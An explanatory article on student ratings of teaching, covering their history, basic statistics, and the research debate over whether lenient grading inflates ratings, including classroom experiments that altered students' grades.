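# Grade leniency and bias in student evaluations of teaching

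## What are student ratings of teaching, and what are they used for?

Student ratings of teaching are the scores that students give a course and its instructor on a form near the end of term. Research papers usually call them student evaluations of teaching, or SETs. Nearly all colleges and universities in North America collect them, and department heads, deans and committees read them when they decide whom to hire, keep, promote and pay more. Instructors also grade the students who rate them. Researchers have studied the ratings and what might distort them since the 1920s, and they still disagree about how to interpret them.

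### How the forms work

*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) describes how universities usually collect student ratings. In the last few weeks of a course, before final grades come out, students rate their agreement with a series of statements, often on a 5-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some statements cover the instructor or the course as a whole, and others cover particular qualities, such as knowledge of the subject, clarity, organization, fairness, availability outside class and use of humor. The university averages the responses and compares the class average with the average for the department or the whole institution.

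Rating forms and reports vary by university. In the University of Washington's *Course Summary Report* (2026) for one course at its Bothell campus, 33 students gave ratings on a scale that runs up to "excellent", worth 5 points. They also reported their weekly hours of work and the grade they expected. The median expected grade was 3.5 on a 4-point scale, or an A-minus. Expected grades matter a great deal in this field because students have them in mind when they fill in the form. The University of Florida's *GatorEvals Quantitative Results Guide* describes a report that shows the class average next to the department and college averages. Georgia Tech (2021) publishes separate five-year norms for classes of different sizes because, it says, class size explains much of the difference in ratings.

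Who fills in the form also matters. In *How Do We Evaluate Teaching?*, a survey that the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) ran in fall 2014, faculty reported that return rates had dropped from 80 percent or more for paper forms completed in class to between 20 and 40 percent online, and that written comments now came mostly from very happy or very unhappy students. The survey also had a low response rate, with 9,314 replies from the roughly 140,000 faculty members who received it, so its figures are the impressions of people who cared enough to reply.

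Most forms are anonymous, for good reason. In *Student Evaluation of College Teaching Effectiveness*, Wachtel (1998) reviewed studies in which students gave somewhat higher ratings when they signed their names or when the instructor stayed in the room, seemingly because they were aware of the instructor's power over them.

### From feedback to personnel decisions

The psychologists Herman Remmers, at Purdue University, and Edwin Guthrie, at the University of Washington, independently developed student ratings in the 1920s. According to Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, both wanted to show teachers how students saw their teaching, and both intended only the teacher to see the results. Kulik (2001), in *Student Ratings*, instead cites Guthrie's own writing to argue that colleges set up ratings from the start both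 to help teachers improve and to help administrators monitor them.

Guthrie did not oppose formal evaluation. Time magazine reported on his plan at Washington for judging teachers who were up for promotion, in which their colleagues would apply standards set by the faculty. But he objected to letting student scores decide the outcome, and in 1953 he warned that treating the ratings as the final measure of a teacher's merit would be "a serious misuse of this information".

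Use of the forms was almost entirely voluntary through the 1960s, but student protest led most American colleges to accept mandatory course evaluations by the end of the decade. *The slow pace of change* (Hampel and Guidry, 2021) describes the evaluations as an inexpensive response to student activists' demands. The job market then gave administrators a use for the results. *How Universities Evaluate Faculty Performance* (Centra, 1977) noted that enrollment had stopped growing and that 60 percent of faculty already had tenure, or permanent appointments. Departments that had spent the 1960s looking for competent instructors now had to choose among them, and numerical ratings made them easier to compare.

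Stroebe and many others report that 29 percent of colleges collected student ratings in 1973, 68 percent in 1983, 86 percent in 1993 and 94 percent in 2010. The surveys behind these figures covered only four-year liberal arts colleges, which are small and put teaching first. Peter Seldin, a professor of management at Pace University, polled their academic deans, and from 1983 on his figures count the colleges whose deans said they "always used" ratings to evaluate teaching. The table below draws on Seldin (1993), in *How Colleges Evaluate Professors, 1983 v. 1993*, for the first two years and on a later survey by Miller and Seldin, published by the AAUP, for the other two.

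| Source of information "always used" (% of colleges) | 1983 | 1993 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student ratings | 67.5 | 85.7 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| Department chair's evaluation | 81.3 | 78.7 | 70.4 | 79.1 |
| Classroom visits | 19.8 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 60.4 |
| Distribution of grades | 4.5 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| Students' exam performance | 3.6 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

In 2010, nearly every college in the survey always looked at what students thought of an instructor. One in ten always looked at the grades the instructor had given, and almost none always looked at how the students did on exams. A committee that sees a high rating but not the grades cannot tell whether the instructor also gave high grades.

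Large universities moved the same way, though less uniformly. Centra cites a 1976 study that found doctoral universities in the American South evaluated faculty mainly to decide on advancement and secondarily to improve instruction. Linse (2017) writes that most institutions now use ratings in annual reviews, merit raises, tenure and promotion, post-tenure reviews, and the hiring and reappointment of faculty outside the tenure system. Kulik adds teaching awards and course assignments. At some universities, students also consult the results when they choose classes.

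Ratings matter most for instructors on short contracts, while tenured professors can largely ignore them. Many who answered the AAUP's survey wrote that short-contract instructors' ratings are used only to decide whether to renew their contracts, and there is statistical evidence that universities act on ratings when making that decision.

The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3345.452* (2025) requires student ratings to make up at least a quarter of the teaching component in the annual review of every full-time faculty member at a state institution. *Section 3345.451* (2025) prescribes standard questions, including whether the instructor keeps the classroom free of political, racial, gender and religious bias. In Canada, Henville's *How to make teaching experience shine in your tenure dossier* (2026) still lists interpreting student evaluations among the things a tenure candidate has to get right.

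Defenders of student ratings reasonably argue that the forms cost little and give students a voice, and that nobody else sits through the whole course. Of the faculty who answered the AAUP's survey, 69 percent saw a need for some kind of student ratings. Respondents split almost evenly, 47 percent to 50, on whether ratings are an effective way to identify good teaching.

### The person judged grades the judges

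Unlike most people under review, professors have power over their reviewers, because they grade the students who rate them. Students have a good idea of their grade by the time they fill out the forms, and the instructor's job may depend on their answers. Stroebe describes this as a bargain in which students need good grades and instructors need good ratings. Even without an explicit deal, an instructor who suspects that strict grading lowers ratings has a reason to grade less strictly. Two thirds of the AAUP's respondents agreed that ratings put upward pressure on grades. American grades rose over the decades in which ratings spread, but that alone doesn't show that ratings caused the rise.

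Using ratings this way raises two questions that people often confuse. One is whether instructors can raise their ratings by means other than better teaching, especially by grading more easily. The other is whether students learn more from instructors with higher ratings. Answering yes to one question does not settle the other.

Student ratings can be influenced by grading and still be a good guide to how much students learn. If ten instructors' ratings ranged from 3.0 to 4.8, following wide differences in how much their students learned, and one instructor gained a tenth of a point by grading more generously, a dean who ranked the ten by rating would still have the order nearly right. Ratings can also be unaffected by grading and useless as a guide to learning, as they would be at a college where students rated instructors according to how much they liked the subject before they enrolled.

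If enough instructors respond to the incentive to grade leniently, and some respond more than others, ratings that once reflected learning may over time come to reflect grades. Evidence that ratings worked well when little depended on them is therefore weaker support for using them in important decisions.

Students may also be unable to report their own learning accurately, whatever grades they get. In a University of Washington press release, Anthony Greenwald, a psychologist at the university, compared them to hospital patients, who know how they feel about their treatment but may be responding more to the doctor's bedside manner than to the doctor's skill.

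### Reading the numbers

A handful of statistical terms come up in nearly every study of ratings.

The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average. It is calculated by squaring each number's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. *Scoring and Reporting Guidelines* gives an example with several sections of 20 respondents each. In one, 1 student strongly agrees that the teaching was good, 11 agree and 8 are neutral. In another, 7 strongly agree, 7 agree and 6 strongly disagree. Scored from 1 to 5, the averages are close, at 3.65 and 3.45, and the median answer in both is "agree". The standard deviations are 0.57 and 1.66, because opinions in the second section were much more divided.

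Researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations of class averages across a department. If class averages have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, an instructor whose average rises from 4.2 to 4.4 has gained half a standard deviation.

A percentile is the share of a group that falls below a given score. In a department with 50 classes, a class that outscores 40 of them is at the 80th percentile. Georgia Tech gives its faculty the scores that mark the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles. Percentiles can make small differences look large, because most students who respond are broadly positive and class averages bunch together. If the averages in the department just described follow a bell curve, those 0.2 points move the instructor from the 50th percentile to about the 69th.

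A correlation (*r*) measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. For example, five sections of one course might have average ratings of 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 and average exam scores of 70, 74, 71, 75 and 75. To find *r*, you first multiply each section's difference from the average rating by its difference from the average exam score, and add up the five products to get 2.2. You then add up the squared differences for ratings (0.40) and for exams (22), multiply the two sums and take the square root, which is about 2.97. Dividing 2.2 by 2.97 gives *r* = 0.74. Higher-rated sections mostly had higher exam scores, though the section rated 3.8 scored higher than the one rated 4.0.

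Kulik uses the statistician Jacob Cohen's rough guide, in which a correlation (*r*) of about 0.10 is small, 0.30 moderate and 0.50 large. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, so even a moderate correlation of 0.30 leaves 91 percent of the variation unaccounted for.

A measure is valid to the degree that it measures what people think it does. Kulik considers student ratings valid if effective teachers get good ratings and ineffective teachers get poor ones. But nobody has a perfect measure of effectiveness to check the ratings against. Exam scores are the usual choice, but the philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out that a teacher can get good exam scores by pressing students so hard that they neglect their other courses. Most researchers therefore check whether ratings agree reasonably well with several imperfect measures.

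Bias is a consistent effect on ratings from something other than the quality of the teaching. Suppose an instructor gives two sections the same lectures and midterm, but adds ten points to every score in one of them. If that section then rates the instructor higher, the difference is bias. A student who rates harshly after a bad morning adds only noise, which tends to average out over a large class. Wachtel stresses that a correlation between ratings and some other factor does not establish bias. Students who expect high grades may rate an instructor well because the grading was generous, or because good teaching led them to work harder and earn better grades.

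### Comparing students and comparing classes

Studies of grades and ratings make two kinds of comparison. Some compare students within a class, to see whether those who expect an A rate the instructor higher than those who expect a C. Others compare whole classes, to see whether classes with higher average grades give higher average ratings.

Ratings can rise with expected grades within each class but fall with them across classes. Suppose that in a history class of 30, ten students expect an A and rate the instructor 4.8, while twenty expect a B and give a 4.3. In a chemistry class of 30, twenty expect an A and give a 4.2, while ten expect a B and give a 3.7. Within each class, the students expecting an A rate the instructor half a point higher, but the chemistry class, which has twice as many of them, has the lower average, 4.03 against 4.47.

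Students in the same class have the same instructor, so differences in teaching between instructors cannot explain why one student gives a higher rating than another. The same teaching may still suit some students better, and those students may learn more and give higher ratings as a result. But a link between grades and ratings within a class is also little evidence of what an instructor would gain by raising everyone's grade. If students react to how they did compared with their classmates, raising all grades would not change the average rating.

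Universities judge instructors on their classes' average ratings, so comparisons between classes are more relevant to those judgments. These comparisons are also harder to interpret, because classes differ in subject, difficulty and the students who sign up. A high average grade can come from a lenient instructor, able students or good teaching. To separate these explanations, researchers need classes that cover the same material, take the same exam and start with similar students.

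## Why do students with higher grades give higher ratings?

Classes that expect higher grades tend to give higher ratings. Critics and defenders of student ratings accept this but disagree about why it happens and how strong the link is.

Greenwald, a Washington psychologist, took up the question because of his own ratings. In 1989 he taught an undergraduate honors seminar and received his best ratings ever at the university. A year later he taught the seminar the same way, with a slightly changed syllabus, and received his worst. In *Validity Concerns and Usefulness of Student Ratings of Instruction*, Greenwald (1997) put the gap at about 2.5 standard deviations, or eight tenths of the way across the university's rankings. He presumed that his teaching had not changed and wondered what else could explain the drop.

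Most specialists at the time thought that research had dealt with the old worry that grades push ratings up. Greenwald sorted studies by the conclusions in their abstracts. Of 71 studies from 1976 to 1980, 25 supported the validity of ratings and 15 found them biased. Of 44 from the next five years, 25 supported ratings and only 3 found bias. Greenwald thought nobody had refuted the concern about grades. Researchers had turned instead to showing that ratings agree with other signs of good teaching, which can be true even if grades also affect ratings. He edited a special section of the journal *American Psychologist* in November 1997 to reopen the matter, and invited contributors who disagreed with him.

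### Five explanations

*Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings* (Greenwald and Gillmore, 1997) compared five explanations of the correlation between grades and ratings.

Defenders of ratings would most like the teaching-effectiveness explanation to be true. Under this explanation, good instructors teach their students more, so the students earn higher grades and rightly give higher ratings.

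Two other explanations concern students' motivation. Some students have what Greenwald and Gillmore call general academic motivation. They work hard, earn good grades and appreciate their instructors in every course they take, so a course that attracts many of them will have both high grades and high ratings. Motivation can also be specific to a course, as when a student who loves history and puts up with chemistry does better in history and rates it more generously. Neither kind of motivation necessarily makes ratings less valid, since the instructor may have attracted or inspired the motivated students.

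In the remaining two explanations, the grade itself changes the rating. One draws on attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain what happens to them. People tend to credit their successes to their own ability or effort and blame their failures on circumstances, so a student who gets a C concludes that the course was badly taught.

The leniency explanation rests on the finding that people like those who praise them, especially when the praise is more than they expected. On this account, a high grade is a form of praise, and students give the instructor higher ratings in return.

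Attribution and leniency have similar implications for an instructor who wants better ratings, because under either one a change in grades would change the ratings. They differ on how much generous grades would help. Under attribution, students credit themselves for an A, so the instructor may gain little from giving one, but they still blame the instructor for a C.

### Four patterns in the Washington data

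Greenwald and Gillmore collected ratings from about 200 classes in each of three academic terms in 1993 and 1994. The instructors had volunteered to use a new form, so the classes were not a random sample of the university's classes. According to the University of Washington press release on the research, the form added two questions. One asked how many hours a week students spent on the course, with eleven choices from under two hours to 22 or more. The other asked how the grade they expected compared with their grades in other courses. The answers let Greenwald and Gillmore look for four patterns that could help distinguish among the five explanations.

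Within a single class, students who expected higher grades gave higher ratings. Greenwald and Gillmore treat this as evidence against the teaching-effectiveness explanation, since classmates have the same instructor. Motivation can explain the pattern, because some students in any class are more motivated than others. Attribution and leniency can also explain it.

Ratings also tracked how a student's grade compared with their usual grades more closely than they tracked the grade itself. If two students both expect a B, the one who usually gets Cs will tend to give a higher rating than the one who usually gets As. Once Greenwald and Gillmore accounted for the relative grade, the grade on the 4-point scale added very little to their prediction of the rating, which nobody had reported before. General motivation doesn't easily explain this, because students who are keen on every subject should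 do well in all of them and have no reason to expect a grade above their own average. Motivation in a particular subject fits better, because a student who is keen on one subject would expect a better grade than usual in it. Attribution and leniency also fit, since students judge whether a grade is a success or a kindness by what they usually get.

In winter 1994 about 100 instructors agreed to add questions to their evaluation forms about the legibility of their handwriting, the audibility of their voice and the quality of classroom facilities, such as the overhead projector. Greenwald and Gillmore analyzed the answers of about 1,600 students in the 66 courses with more than ten respondents. Within classes, students who expected higher grades rated all three more highly, although classmates were rating the same handwriting, voice and facilities. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in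 which a good or bad overall impression influences judgments about unrelated details. The effect was smaller than the one on overall course ratings but statistically very stable.

Seating may explain part of the halo without any bias, because students who sit near the front tend to get higher grades and can also see and hear better. But seating should have little effect on students' judgment of whether a room has a projector. A harder problem for Greenwald and Gillmore is that classes with higher average grades did not rate handwriting, voice or facilities any better than other classes did. They count this against the motivation explanations, which in their view imply a difference between classes as well. The same reasoning seems to apply to leniency, because if a generous grade makes a student rate everything higher, a class full of generous grades should rate the handwriting higher. The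 comparison covered 66 courses, which may have been too few to detect a small difference, and Greenwald and Gillmore asked these questions in only one term.

The fourth pattern is that students reported working harder in courses where they expected lower grades. If grades reflect learning and learning takes effort, the opposite should hold. Both motivation explanations imply that higher grades go with more work, and the effective teaching explanation implies the same, or no relation if good teachers are more efficient. The attribution explanation makes no clear prediction. Leniency predicts the pattern because students of a strict grader have to work hard to avoid a very low grade.

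The table shows how Greenwald and Gillmore scored the five explanations.

| Explanation | Link within classes | Relative grade matters more | Halo on handwriting, voice and facilities | Lower grades, more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching effectiveness | No | No | No | No |
| General motivation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Course-specific motivation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
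| Leniency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Leniency is the only explanation with a full row, and Greenwald and Gillmore conclude that it is the best account of the correlation. They accept that students of highly rated instructors learn somewhat more, but argue that ratings also reflect grading standards. In the companion paper *No Pain, No Gain?* (1997), they guessed that student achievement explains about 20 percent of the variation in ratings, leniency another 20 percent, and other sources the remaining 60 percent. They called the figure for achievement "perhaps optimistic".

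The workload result is the weakest support for their conclusion about ratings. It suggests that a high average grade is often a sign of an easy course, and therefore that expected grades reflect a good deal of leniency, but it does not show that students reward leniency with higher ratings. The pattern may also reflect differences between subjects rather than instructors' choices, since a physics department may set more work and give lower grades than a drama department no matter who teaches.

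### How large the effect would be

Greenwald and Gillmore estimated the strength of the link with a structural equation model, which treats expected grades and opinions of the course as underlying quantities that several questions on the form measure imperfectly. The path coefficient from expected grades to ratings averaged .45 over the three terms, meaning that the model predicts a rise of .45 standard deviations in ratings when expected grades rise by one standard deviation. Greenwald and Gillmore say the effect could be as large as .50.

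Suppose an instructor who has been grading one standard deviation below the university average starts grading one standard deviation above it. At .50 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of grades, this would raise the instructor's ratings by one standard deviation. If the ratings began half a standard deviation below average, they would end half a standard deviation above, which on a bell curve is a move from the 31st percentile to the 69th. In a department where average class ratings have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the instructor would go from 4.0 to 4.4.

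An instructor would have to go from distinctly strict to distinctly generous grading to raise ratings that much, and the calculation assumes that leniency accounts for the whole path. If good teaching or keen students produce part of the correlation, changing grades alone would raise ratings less, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate for these courses.

### The case for good teaching

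The main opposing article in the special section was *Making Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness Effective* (1997), by Herbert Marsh and Lawrence Roche, education researchers at the University of Western Sydney. They think the correlation is much smaller. Their best estimate is .20, from a 1976 study of 9,194 classes at many universities, and they say it is certainly no higher than .30. A later study of 55,549 classes by John Centra found only .11, according to Marsh (2007), in *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching*.

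Part of the gap between .20 and .45 comes from differences in method. Marsh and Roche report plain correlations between average expected grades and average ratings. Greenwald and Gillmore's model removes some of the noise in the questions, which usually makes a relationship look stronger, and it gives the most weight to the relative grade. If leniency explained all of a correlation of .20, the instructor in the earlier example would move from about the 42nd percentile to the 58th. With a correlation of .11, the move would be from about the 46th to the 54th.

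Murcray, writing for a university teaching center in *Will grading easier result in higher course evaluation ratings*, describes a more recent study by Calkins, Crooker and Shi (2022). It compared the grades that instructors at one large university gave over eleven years with the same students' overall grade point averages. How closely an instructor's grades matched those averages explained 4.8 percent of the variation in ratings. Murcray takes this as evidence that instructors cannot get good ratings by grading easily. But 4.8 percent corresponds to a correlation of about .22, almost exactly Marsh and Roche's figure, and the study could not show what caused the correlation. Murcray recommends working on clarity instead, because five questions about matters such as clear objectives and intellectual challenge explained 77 percent of the variation. Those questions came from the same rating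 form, so it is not surprising that the answers agreed with the overall ratings. One of the five also asked whether grades reflected the quality of the student's work.

Marsh and Roche also dispute what the Washington patterns mean. They point out that the same teaching can suit some classmates better than others, and that a student who gets a better grade than usual may have learned more than usual. The second point is a good one, because a whole class could expect better grades than its members usually get if the instructor were either excellent or lenient. Comparing students' grades with their usual grades removes differences in general ability, but it doesn't distinguish good teaching from lenient grading.

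They are less persuasive when they say that correlations within a class are irrelevant. They reason that an instructor applies the same standards to everyone in a class, so only differences between classes can reveal leniency. That is true of the size of the effect. But the leniency explanation also depends on students' own grades affecting their judgment, and evidence from within classes bears on whether they do. The handwriting result suggests that they do.

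Marsh and Roche urged readers to work out for themselves how real learning might produce all the patterns. Greenwald and Gillmore replied, "We wish readers good luck in this effort," and added that their own attempts had failed. They defend their conclusion as the best single explanation of everything they found, but the patterns may have several causes. Keen students could produce the link between grades and ratings within classes, differences between subjects could produce the workload pattern, and a halo effect could influence the answers about handwriting. Leniency could still add a little or a lot to the correlation between classes.

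Marsh and Roche use a form, the Students' Evaluation of Educational Quality, that scores nine aspects of teaching separately. The correlation with class-average expected grades was close to zero for breadth of coverage, .29 for how much students felt they had learned and .31 for group interaction. The correlation with learning is expected if grades reflect learning. Marsh and Roche attribute the one with group interaction to small advanced seminars, where discussion is better and grades are higher. *Effects of Grading Leniency and Low Workload on Students' Evaluations of Teaching* (Marsh and Roche, 2000) again reports that ratings of organization and enthusiasm were unrelated to grades. If students were simply repaying a good grade, we might expect them to raise those scores too.

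Students' interest in the subject before the course began accounted for about a third of the link between expected grades and ratings. Most instructors have little influence over that interest, and it doesn't depend on how strictly they grade.

Marsh and Roche rely most on multisection studies, in which sections with higher exam scores also gave higher ratings. They cite correlations between ratings and exam scores of .30 to .40, which are larger than the correlations between ratings and expected grades, and infer that leniency explains little of the relationship between grades and ratings. This does not quite follow, because students in a section that does well on the exam are also likely to expect better grades, so some of the correlation with learning could be due to satisfaction with grades. Greenwald pointed out that Marsh had acknowledged this in a 1992 review with Michael Dunkin. Other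 researchers have since disputed whether the correlation with learning is that large.

### Controlling for what students say they learned

If researchers could measure how much each class learned, they could compare classes that learned equal amounts and see whether the ones with higher grades still gave higher ratings. Different courses have different exams, so there is usually no such measure. Several researchers have used students' reports of their progress instead.

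The largest study of this kind, *Will Teachers Receive Higher Student Evaluations by Giving Higher Grades* (Centra, 2003), analyzed more than 50,000 college courses that used the same rating form. It controlled for subject area, class size, teaching method and students' reports of what they had learned. Reported learning had a large effect on ratings. After Centra controlled for it, expected grades generally had no effect, and natural science courses in which students expected As received lower ratings than others. Marsh and Roche (2000) found the same with a smaller dataset.

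*Distinguishing between good (useful) and bad workload on students' evaluations of teaching* (Marsh, 2001) reanalyzed data that Greenwald and Gillmore had published. The correlation between grades and ratings disappeared when Marsh controlled separately for the hours students considered valuable and the hours they considered wasted, along with other background variables.

These are the strongest results supporting Marsh's view, and they would be decisive if students' reports of learning were reliable. But the reports come from the same students, on the same form, at the same time as the ratings. Suppose two classes are taught equally well and learn the same amount, but one expects an A on average and the other a B. The A students decide they must have learned a lot and rate both their learning and their instructor 4.5, while the B students rate both 4.1. A researcher who compares only students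 with equal reported learning will find that grades make no difference to ratings, even though grades caused the entire gap in this example.

The numbers would look the same if the first class had really learned more. Reported learning would then be accurate, and controlling for it would be correct. The researcher cannot tell from the regression which case is true. Marsh and Roche themselves urged caution about using reported learning in place of actual learning, and the answers about handwriting support that caution. If an expected grade can change what students say about a projector, it can presumably change what they say about their own progress.

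Marsh has also tried to measure leniency directly, by asking instructors to place themselves on a scale from easy to strict. Their answers agreed somewhat with their students' views of their grading, but had little relation to most ratings of their teaching, with correlations between −.16 and .19. In a separate study, instructors who described themselves as easy graders received slightly lower overall course ratings than others. These results count against the leniency explanation, but they depend on instructors knowing how their standards compare with their colleagues', and most instructors rarely see how other people grade.

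### Do students punish hard work?

Marsh and Roche found, as have other large studies, that courses with more work and more difficult material receive somewhat higher ratings. Instructors' ratings of their own teaching follow a similar pattern. Many faculty believe the opposite, but Marsh and Roche call the idea that a light workload leads to good ratings a popular myth.

In their 2000 study and in Centra's data, ratings rose with workload only up to a point near the top of the scale, then leveled off or fell slightly. Centra's students rated courses highest when they considered the difficulty "just right", and lower when they found the course too hard or too elementary. In Marsh's reanalysis of the Washington data, time that students thought well spent went with higher ratings and more reported learning, while time they thought wasted went with lower ratings.

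The positive link between workload and ratings is compatible with Greenwald and Gillmore's finding that courses with more work had lower grades. Marsh himself reports that classes expecting lower grades see their courses as more difficult. An instructor can assign a lot of useful work and still grade generously, and would probably be well liked for both. The link is therefore evidence against the idea that students want to do nothing, but much weaker evidence about how they respond to a disappointing grade.

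Brodie, in *Do Students Report that Easy Professors Are Excellent Teachers*, came closer to testing what faculty complain about, high grades for little work. He collected 1,939 evaluations from 75 first-year classes in 15 disciplines and found that students reported less studying in classes where they expected higher grades. He then looked at courses in which different sections had very different grades. The professor who gave the highest grades for the least studying received the best ratings, and students also said that this professor taught the most intellectually challenging course.

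Comparing sections of the same course removes the differences between subjects that complicate the Washington workload result. It is hard to see why students would call a course the most challenging when they studied for it the least, unless a favorable impression of the course had influenced that answer. However, an exceptionally efficient teacher or a section of well-prepared students might have produced the same figures. Brodie also argues that other studies understate the effect of leniency because most classes have similar average grades, which leaves little variation to correlate with ratings.

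### Punishment without reward

Griffin (2004), in *Grading leniency, grade discrepancy, and student ratings of instruction*, asked 754 undergraduates what grade they expected and what grade they thought they deserved. Students who expected less than they deserved rated most aspects of teaching lower, but those who expected more showed little sign of giving higher ratings. This is what attribution theory implies, since students can take credit for unexpectedly good grades and blame the instructor for bad ones.

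The link between grades and ratings was similarly uneven in Marsh's data. It weakened as grades rose in both the 2000 study and the 2001 reanalysis, and Marsh and Roche found no relation at all among classes with high grades. An instructor whose students already expect mostly As would then gain little in ratings by raising grades further. A strict instructor could still receive much lower ratings, particularly where other instructors have accustomed students to high grades.

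Generous grading could still protect ratings. In Griffin's study, the grade a student "deserves" is the one the student thinks is fair, so an instructor who raises a C to a B may avoid a penalty from a student who already believed the work had earned a B. The instructor would gain by avoiding the student's disappointment, even though the student would not see the grade as generous.

Griffin also found that students who saw their instructor as a lenient grader gave higher ratings on 11 of 12 aspects of teaching. This conflicts with Marsh, who asked students and instructors about leniency and found almost no relation between it and ratings. Griffin's question about leniency is open to the halo problem, because students who like an instructor for other reasons may describe the grading more kindly. His result on disappointing grades has a similar weakness, because a student who already dislikes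 an instructor may then decide that the grade is unfair.

### What correlations cannot separate

To isolate the effect of leniency, researchers have to measure both what students learned and the ability and interest they brought to the course, but each available measure has a flaw that makes it hard to tell leniency from good teaching. Students' reports of how much they learned may depend on their grades. Comparing course grades with students' grade point averages accounts for ability, but a class that earns higher grades than its students usually get may have had an excellent teacher rather than a lenient one. Students' opinions of an instructor may also affect their grades, as when those who dislike the instructor stop working.

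Wilbert McKeachie, a University of Michigan psychologist who wrote the closing article of the 1997 section, concluded that all the contributors considered ratings valid and agreed that grading leniency can affect their level. They disagreed about how much, and about whether universities should adjust ratings for it. Marsh and Roche feared that an adjustment based on expected grades would penalize good teachers whose students got high grades because they learned more. That risk is serious only if Marsh, rather than Greenwald, is right about the cause of the correlation.

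Stroebe, in *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, argues for leniency as the explanation because students of highly rated instructors do worse in later courses, which would be strange if good teaching had produced both their grades and their ratings. A more direct test is to change the grades while keeping the teaching the same. Greenwald and Gillmore doubted that student ratings could ever measure leniency directly and thought such experiments were the best way to study it. Researchers had already run several in real classrooms, mostly in the 1970s, and found that altered grades changed ratings. Marsh and Roche considered those experiments badly flawed. Greenwald complained that none of the critics had repeated them in a classroom with better methods.

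## Does easier grading by itself raise ratings?

In the 1970s and early 1980s, several instructors deliberately graded students in their own courses strictly or leniently to see how this affected their ratings. More recently, economists have studied colleges whose rules forced some instructors to grade less generously. Most of these studies find that grades affect ratings. The evidence is stronger that low grades reduce ratings than that high grades raise them.

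### Experiments in real courses

Powell (1977) taught separate sections of a course on the psychology of learning under strict, moderate and lenient grading standards, and kept the rest of the course the same. Students rated the instructor and the course lower under stricter standards, on every question on the form. But students under stricter standards did better on the objective part of the final test.

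In a second experiment, Powell taught two sections of introductory psychology with the same textbook, notes and grading criteria, but tested one every week and the other every two weeks. The weekly section scored 11.9 percent higher on average, got much better grades, and gave substantially higher ratings on every question. This result is weak evidence about leniency, because the standard was the same for both sections and the students with weekly tests had apparently learned more. Unlike the first experiment, it fits the teaching-effectiveness explanation well.

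Holmes (1972), Vasta and Sarmiento (1979), Worthington and Wong (1979) and Chacko (1983) also altered grades in courses they were teaching. The table describes their designs. Its last column gives Marsh and Roche's (1997) count of the rating-form questions that had a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.

| Experiment | Who got which grades | Questions with a significant difference |
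|---|---|---|
| Holmes | Random groups within one class; some students got grades that contradicted what they had reason to expect | 5 of 19 |
| Worthington and Wong | Random groups within one class; students got "good", "satisfactory" or "poor" whatever their work was like | 10 of 23 for satisfactory against poor; 1 of 23 for good against the others |
| Vasta and Sarmiento | Whole sections, some graded more liberally | 7 of 50, one of them in the wrong direction |
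| Chacko | Whole sections, some graded more strictly | No test between sections |

Worthington and Wong found that getting a "poor" instead of a "satisfactory" lowered students' answers to nearly half the questions, but getting a "good" made almost no difference. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that an instructor who inflates grades "will be much more likely to receive positive evaluations". The results roughly fit attribution theory, although the theory also predicts higher ratings from students with good grades than from students with poor ones. Comparing the students with good grades to the satisfactory and poor students combined may have blurred that gap.

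Greenwald pooled the results of the classroom experiments in an unpublished meta-analysis and found a medium to large effect on average. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about 0.5 standard deviations and a large one about 0.8.

### How well the objections hold up

Marsh and Roche thought the experiments, along with a later one by Blunt (1991), were too flawed to support any claim of leniency bias. They objected partly because the researchers had lied to students about their grades, arguing that deception rarely gives clear results and that current ethical rules would presumably forbid it. These objections help explain why, as Greenwald complained, the critics never repeated the experiments with better methods, but they don't show that the results were wrong.

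Their complaints about design are more serious. The researchers taught the classes themselves, and an instructor who knows which section is getting the low grades may treat it more coldly without meaning to. Powell, Vasta and Sarmiento, and Chacko each graded whole sections by different standards, and two sections can differ for many reasons, such as the hour at which they meet.

Holmes and, in a separate study, Worthington and Wong avoided both problems by randomly dividing a single class, so that students with different grades had attended the same lectures. But the grades were unrealistic. Worthington and Wong's had no connection to the students' work, and both studies revealed the grades just before students filled in the forms. A student who writes a good exam and gets a "poor" has a real grievance, so a low rating for fairness may be accurate. Ordinary strict graders announce their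 standards and give better work better grades. The two experiments are good evidence that students give lower ratings when a grade looks wrong, but weaker evidence about how they rate an instructor who is merely demanding. Both also compare classmates with each other, so they provide little evidence about what happens to ratings when everyone's grade goes up.

The two groups of experiments have different weaknesses, so no single flaw explains why ratings moved with grades in both. Reliably estimating the size of the effect from these experiments is much harder.

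Marsh and Roche also objected that Powell had changed more than leniency, because the strict standard affected how hard students worked and how much they learned. Students may have given lower ratings because of the extra work, regardless of their grades. This is a fair point about the cause of the drop, but it is less reassuring for anyone who uses ratings to judge teaching, since an instructor who adopts a strict standard makes students work harder and gets lower ratings.

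Finally, Marsh and Roche argued that the effects were weak, since most questions showed no significant difference. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 19 or 23 questions and two or three in 50. The counts in the table are mostly higher than that, though answers on the same form tend to move together, which can produce false clusters of significant results. Counting significant results is also a poor way to measure the size of an effect when classes are small. If lenient grading raised every answer by half a standard deviation and a researcher compared two groups of 30 students, each question would have only about an even chance of showing a significant difference. Ten of 23 is close to what this medium effect would produce in groups of that size. Five of 19 and seven of 50 suggest a smaller effect, or smaller groups.

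Many of the significant differences were on questions about grades and fairness, where Marsh and Roche would expect a drop anyway. But Powell's strict grading lowered the answers to every question on the form.

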